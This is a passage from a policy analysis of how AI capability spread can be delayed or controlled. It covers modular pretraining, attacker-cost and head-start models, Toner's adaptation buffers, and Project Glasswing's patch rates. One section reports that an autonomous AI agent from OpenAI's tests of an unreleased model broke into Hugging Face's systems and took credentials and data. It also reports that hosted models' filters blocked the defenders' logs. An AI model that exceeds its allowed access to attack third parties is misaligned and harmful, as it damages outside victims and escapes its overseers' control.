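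Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to avoid that choice by putting knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate module. During training, text about virology mainly adjusts the virology module, which the developer can later remove. One training run can therefore produce a full version for approved users and a reduced version for publication. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each purpose. It worked much better than filtering when half the training text lacked subject labels, as might happen with a huge collection of internet text.

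One of the modules covered cybersecurity, but Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted research papers on the subject. A model that is bad at predicting those papers might still find a flaw in a program. Roland and colleagues also accept that if two skills overlap enough, it may be impossible to separate them by any method.

### One developer's filter and everyone else's models

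Filtering asks fairly little of a developer. It is cheap compared with training and seems to leave general ability intact, though a biotechnology company might prefer a model that knows virology. The difficulty is that attackers can choose among models. If restoring a filtered model costs R and switching to an unfiltered model of similar ability costs S, an attacker pays the smaller of the two:

cost to the attacker = min(R, S)

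As long as such a model is free to download, S is close to zero and the filter adds almost nothing, however high R is. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety tests.

If every leading developer filtered its next models, the public would still have the biology knowledge in today's open models, but that knowledge would stop improving with each release. This would matter because models are improving quickly, but the gain would disappear if one capable developer refused to take part. Reactor conversion depends much less on everyone taking part. When Kyoto University changed its fuel, there was one fewer place to steal highly enriched uranium from, whatever Russia did with its own reactors.

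## A head start for defenders: the Hugging Face intrusion and a model of who is delayed

Filters, licences and export controls are meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but its spread can also protect people. Defenders need capable models too, and may have fewer ways to get them than skilled attackers do. The best-known example is from July 2026 and involves Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts many open models.

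### Hosted models that refused to help

An autonomous AI agent, which OpenAI later traced to its own tests of an unreleased model, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some internal datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

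The team first sent the records to leading hosted models. The records were full of real attack commands, so they were blocked by the providers' filters, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. Fortune (2026) noted that the switch to a Chinese model got more attention than the intrusion.

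The episode shows that restrictions on hosted models can stop a defender who urgently needs one while the attacker ignores them, and that the defender can use an open model instead. Controls on publication could not have prevented the attack, since nobody had published the weights of the model behind it.

One case cannot show how often this happens. Nobody ran the same analysis with and without GLM-5.2, and nobody knows how quickly the providers would have lifted the block if Hugging Face had asked. The company also had engineers and hardware that a small hospital would lack. It earns its money from open models, which gives it a reason to publicise their successes, although it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

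The case is also stronger evidence for giving defenders a capable model than for giving everybody one. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a tested model on their own servers without anyone publishing it. Providers could also offer an emergency mode for identified responders, with detailed logs and a review afterwards. Anthropic already had a programme that lifts some restrictions for vetted security professionals. Such schemes would have covered a company as prominent as Hugging Face, but they might not reach a volunteer who maintains widely used software and doesn't know the schemes exist.

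### Who finds a substitute first

Commey also calculated whom a developer delays by withholding a model, using three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as intelligence services and organised criminals, have several ways to get a substitute, including theft and foreign releases. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect systems. Opportunists attack only if the tools are easy to get.

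Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, which is the sum of the rates for all the routes open to it. The average wait is 1/λ years. If we divide a period of t years into n short intervals, a group's chance of success in each is about λt/n, so its chance of failing in all of them is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), the chance that the group is still waiting after t years.

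If the developer withholds the model, the group therefore has the capability after t years with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer publishes, the group has it for certain. Let q stand for how useful the capability is to the group. Publication then adds:

q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q × e^(−λt)

The table applies this to Commey's baseline rates, with q the same for everyone.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Gain at six months | Gain at one year | Gain at two years |
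| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.62q | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.70q | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunists with no substitute | 0 | No end | q | q | q |

Publication adds more for defenders than for skilled adversaries because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. This result depends on how quickly each group finds substitutes. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, and publication adds about 3.7 times as much for the adversaries. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. At the baseline rates and a one-year horizon, publishing a model that was about 28 per cent more useful to adversaries than to defenders would add equally for both.

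The opportunists gain the most, which complicates using this result as an argument for openness. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in either kind of attacker's hands as it prevents in the defenders'. After a year, publication has then added 1.39q of harm and 0.50q of protection, so to break even, defenders would have to prevent about 2.8 times as much harm with each unit as attackers cause. That is possible, since one volunteer's patch can protect millions of machines, but somebody would have to show it for the model in question.

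### Losses that nobody can undo

Commey adds a separate one-time cost, I, for losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies. The model counts ordinary misuse only in the running costs. On an abstract scale, the baseline value of I is 0.38 for open weights published with restrictions, 0.52 for weights with almost none, and zero for a hosted model. Commey also tries positive values for hosted models, because a provider could suffer a theft or come under political control.

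This cost can matter even when restriction no longer works against the main adversary. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another one does not hold that state back and may deprive defenders of a tool. Publication is then better overall if its net benefit per year, after subtracting misuse by opportunists, exceeds I times the discount rate. Commey's discount rate is 35 per cent, so if I is 0.38, the benefit must be more than 0.13 a year.

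The discount rate deserves more attention than Commey gives it. At 35 per cent, a harm ten years from now counts for about 3 per cent of the same harm today. Publication is irreversible because a published file can stay in circulation for decades, and an estimate of I at this rate would almost ignore harms from most of that period.

### When a head start helps

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later. The idea of releasing a model in stages goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days. In Commey's account, the defenders get a real head start only if they have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish this work, λ the adversaries' rate and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance of success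 is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders win the race when there is no deadline, and the rest of the formula adjusts for the deadline. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average. The table compares this baseline with a case where they take two years on average, keeping λ at 0.95.

| Average time defenders need | Four-month head start | One-year head start | No publication at all |
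| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About five months | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| Two years | 13% | 26% | 34% |

Fast defenders with four months do better than slow defenders with unlimited time, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes. Commey therefore recommends ending a head start when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as tested patches for the most important software, rather than on a fixed date.

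Commey then compared four policies: hosted access only, a head start followed by publication, immediate publication with restrictions, and immediate publication with almost no restrictions. Skilled adversaries remove the restrictions, but some opportunists are put off by them. With the baseline values, the best policy was a head start of 1.72 years, which did slightly better than immediate publication with restrictions. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, because the calculation capped the head start at two years and the result was close to that cap.

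Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate publication with restrictions came first in 44 per cent, the head start in 31 per cent, hosted access in 18 per cent and almost unrestricted publication in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and the share for hosted access varied between 8 and 32 per cent when Commey narrowed or widened the range of values.

Nobody has measured the rates, and Commey calls them illustrative. Open models trail hosted ones by an estimated four to seven months in hacking, but that lag doesn't measure how long a given gang or hospital needs to obtain a model and put it to use. The formula also treats each group's wait as independent, although a single open release such as Kimi K3's gives every group a substitute on the same day. If a comparable open model were certain to appear in four months, withholding this one would delay even the opportunists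 by only four months, and publishing it would make no difference to any group a year later.

The model still helps show what an argument about delay has to establish. A developer who claims that a delay gives defenders time should be able to say whom the delay affects and what defenders will finish during it, because hosted access also protects the company's revenue, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

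### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argued that the main purpose of delay should be to prepare society for a capability that will spread anyway. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reasoning that the spread of AI gets harder to control as more developers can build advanced systems.

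Toner thinks governments can track the most advanced models, which need huge computing clusters, but cannot restrict a fixed level of capability for long, because reaching it gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls there would become both more invasive and less effective.

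Toner calls the useful period an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting. If open models follow a hosted one by four months and nobody predicted the capability, the buffer is four months. It would be sixteen months if researchers had used tests to predict the capability a year before the hosted model appeared. Better forecasting may therefore add more time than any delay a single company can impose.

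For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak detection and screening of DNA orders. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

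One reader asked Toner why governments, if they could coordinate, should not slow AI development instead, and another called the buffers unjust. Slowing development is compatible with buffers and would lengthen all of them, but it depends on an agreement that does not exist. The complaint about fairness has some merit, because early access has to go to some defenders before others.

Toner raises the more serious problem that the buffer may be too short. Somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new threats may arrive at once. Toner also excludes the danger of losing control of AI systems from the argument, since societies have no experience of adapting to that. Whether buffers work against misuse depends largely on how quickly defenders act once they have the tools, and there is now some evidence on this for software.

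### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

The largest trial so far of giving defenders a head start is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began on 7 April 2026. The company withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find flaws in their own software. Anthropic explained that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

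Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and many of which are maintained by volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects, and they had patched 75, or 14 per cent.

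Some of the delay was normal, as the maintainers were still within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several told Anthropic they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to report more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably counts only finished patches, which would make the average too low.

The proportion patched had not improved by the autumn. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent. At the pace since April, roughly 90 patches a month, fixing the rest would take about four years even if nobody found another flaw.

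Critics have drawn harsher conclusions. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed, 15 of them since September. Poireault (2026) brought that count to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

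Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this count against Anthropic's own and found that part of the criticism is based on a misreading. Outsiders can see only the open-source results, not what companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The 5,087 disclosed flaws are also a fairer basis for comparison than the 37,966 findings, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Still, about seven in eight of the disclosed flaws had no known patch.

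Mozilla and the volunteers seem to differ mostly in who does the repairs. A company with paid engineers can change its own code at once. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers first have to work out which reports are real. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Giving everybody a better model for finding flaws would do little for such projects unless the same model, or people paid to do the work, also produced fixes that maintainers could trust.

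Mythos Preview's head start may already be nearly over. If open models trail by the usual lag in hacking, a comparable one would arrive between August and November 2026, though the lag may be longer after such a large jump.

### Patches, deadlines and Gold Eagle

Once a patch exists, users still have to install it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that organisations may now have only hours between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks, and that Microsoft issued fixes for more than 600 flaws in July, a record. In March, the security company Mandiant found that attacks were already arriving an average of seven days before the patch.

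Flaws in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites, show how this works even when nobody attributes the discovery to AI. On 21 October, US agencies urged users to install fixes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws*). Six days later, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that hackers were exploiting the flaws and that federal agencies had until that Thursday to apply the patches. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can set this kind of deadline for federal agencies but not for most other websites that use PHP. If 95 per cent of a million sites updated within a week, 50,000 would still be open to attack.

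The US government's main attempt to speed up repairs is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House (2026) launched it in mid-July and said it had begun to take in and prioritise reports of software flaws, but did not say how many flaws had been fixed. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle's software checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that pass go into the existing system for telling software makers about flaws before the public learns of them.

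Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected experts' views a month after the clearinghouse launched. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on disclosing flaws, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it sent checked reports and fixes to everyone affected. But she said the university group that handles the reports had too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will still go straight to the software's maintainers. A single store of unpatched flaws would also be an obvious target for hackers.

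Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, thought the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Glasswing's results support his view. Removing duplicates saves maintainers some time, but the bigger problem is a shortage of people to write, test and install patches.

The evidence so far only partly supports the claim that wide access helps defenders most. Commey's calculations include a case in which everyone gets the weights on the same day but needs time to put them to use. In that case, immediate publication with restrictions beats a head start only if defenders can use the weights sooner than skilled adversaries. Companies that repair their own code may be quick enough, but volunteer projects and the owners of old systems mostly aren't. Software could still become much safer in the long run, because flaws that developers find before release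 don't need patches.

### Biology and nuclear weapons

A software patch can reach millions of computers in a day at almost no cost. No biological defense can be distributed that quickly or cheaply. A vaccine has to go through development, human trials and manufacturing, and then the public has to be persuaded to take it. A model can help with the early research, but it can't shorten a clinical trial by much or build a factory. In Commey's terms, μ is low, and a head start of a few months would rarely be enough.

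A short buffer calls for defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. A government can stockpile protective equipment in advance, and the companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Both also work against attackers who don't use AI. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If written tests are the only measure, open models may since have ended it.

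Publishing a model also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Software has a great many maintainers, and many of them could use an open model on code that nobody else will check. Vaccine developers and public health agencies are fewer and easier to identify, so an AI developer can give them private access. Since opportunists still gain nearly all of q, the case for withholding is considerably stronger for dangerous biology than for hacking.

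Defence against nuclear weapons has stayed weak for eighty years. Some countries have missile defences, but one warhead that gets through can destroy a city, so nuclear powers have relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. Governments therefore had to keep the number of nuclear states small indefinitely. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the cost of doing so is enormous, and the need for enriched uranium made the limit at least somewhat enforceable.

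Delaying a bomb programme was worthwhile even though nobody had a good defence to build in the meantime, because a government still years from a weapon could fall, lose interest or accept an ally's protection. A developer who delays an open release by four months can't expect the people who would misuse the model to change their minds in that time. The delay helps only if defenders use it to put patches, screening and equipment in place.
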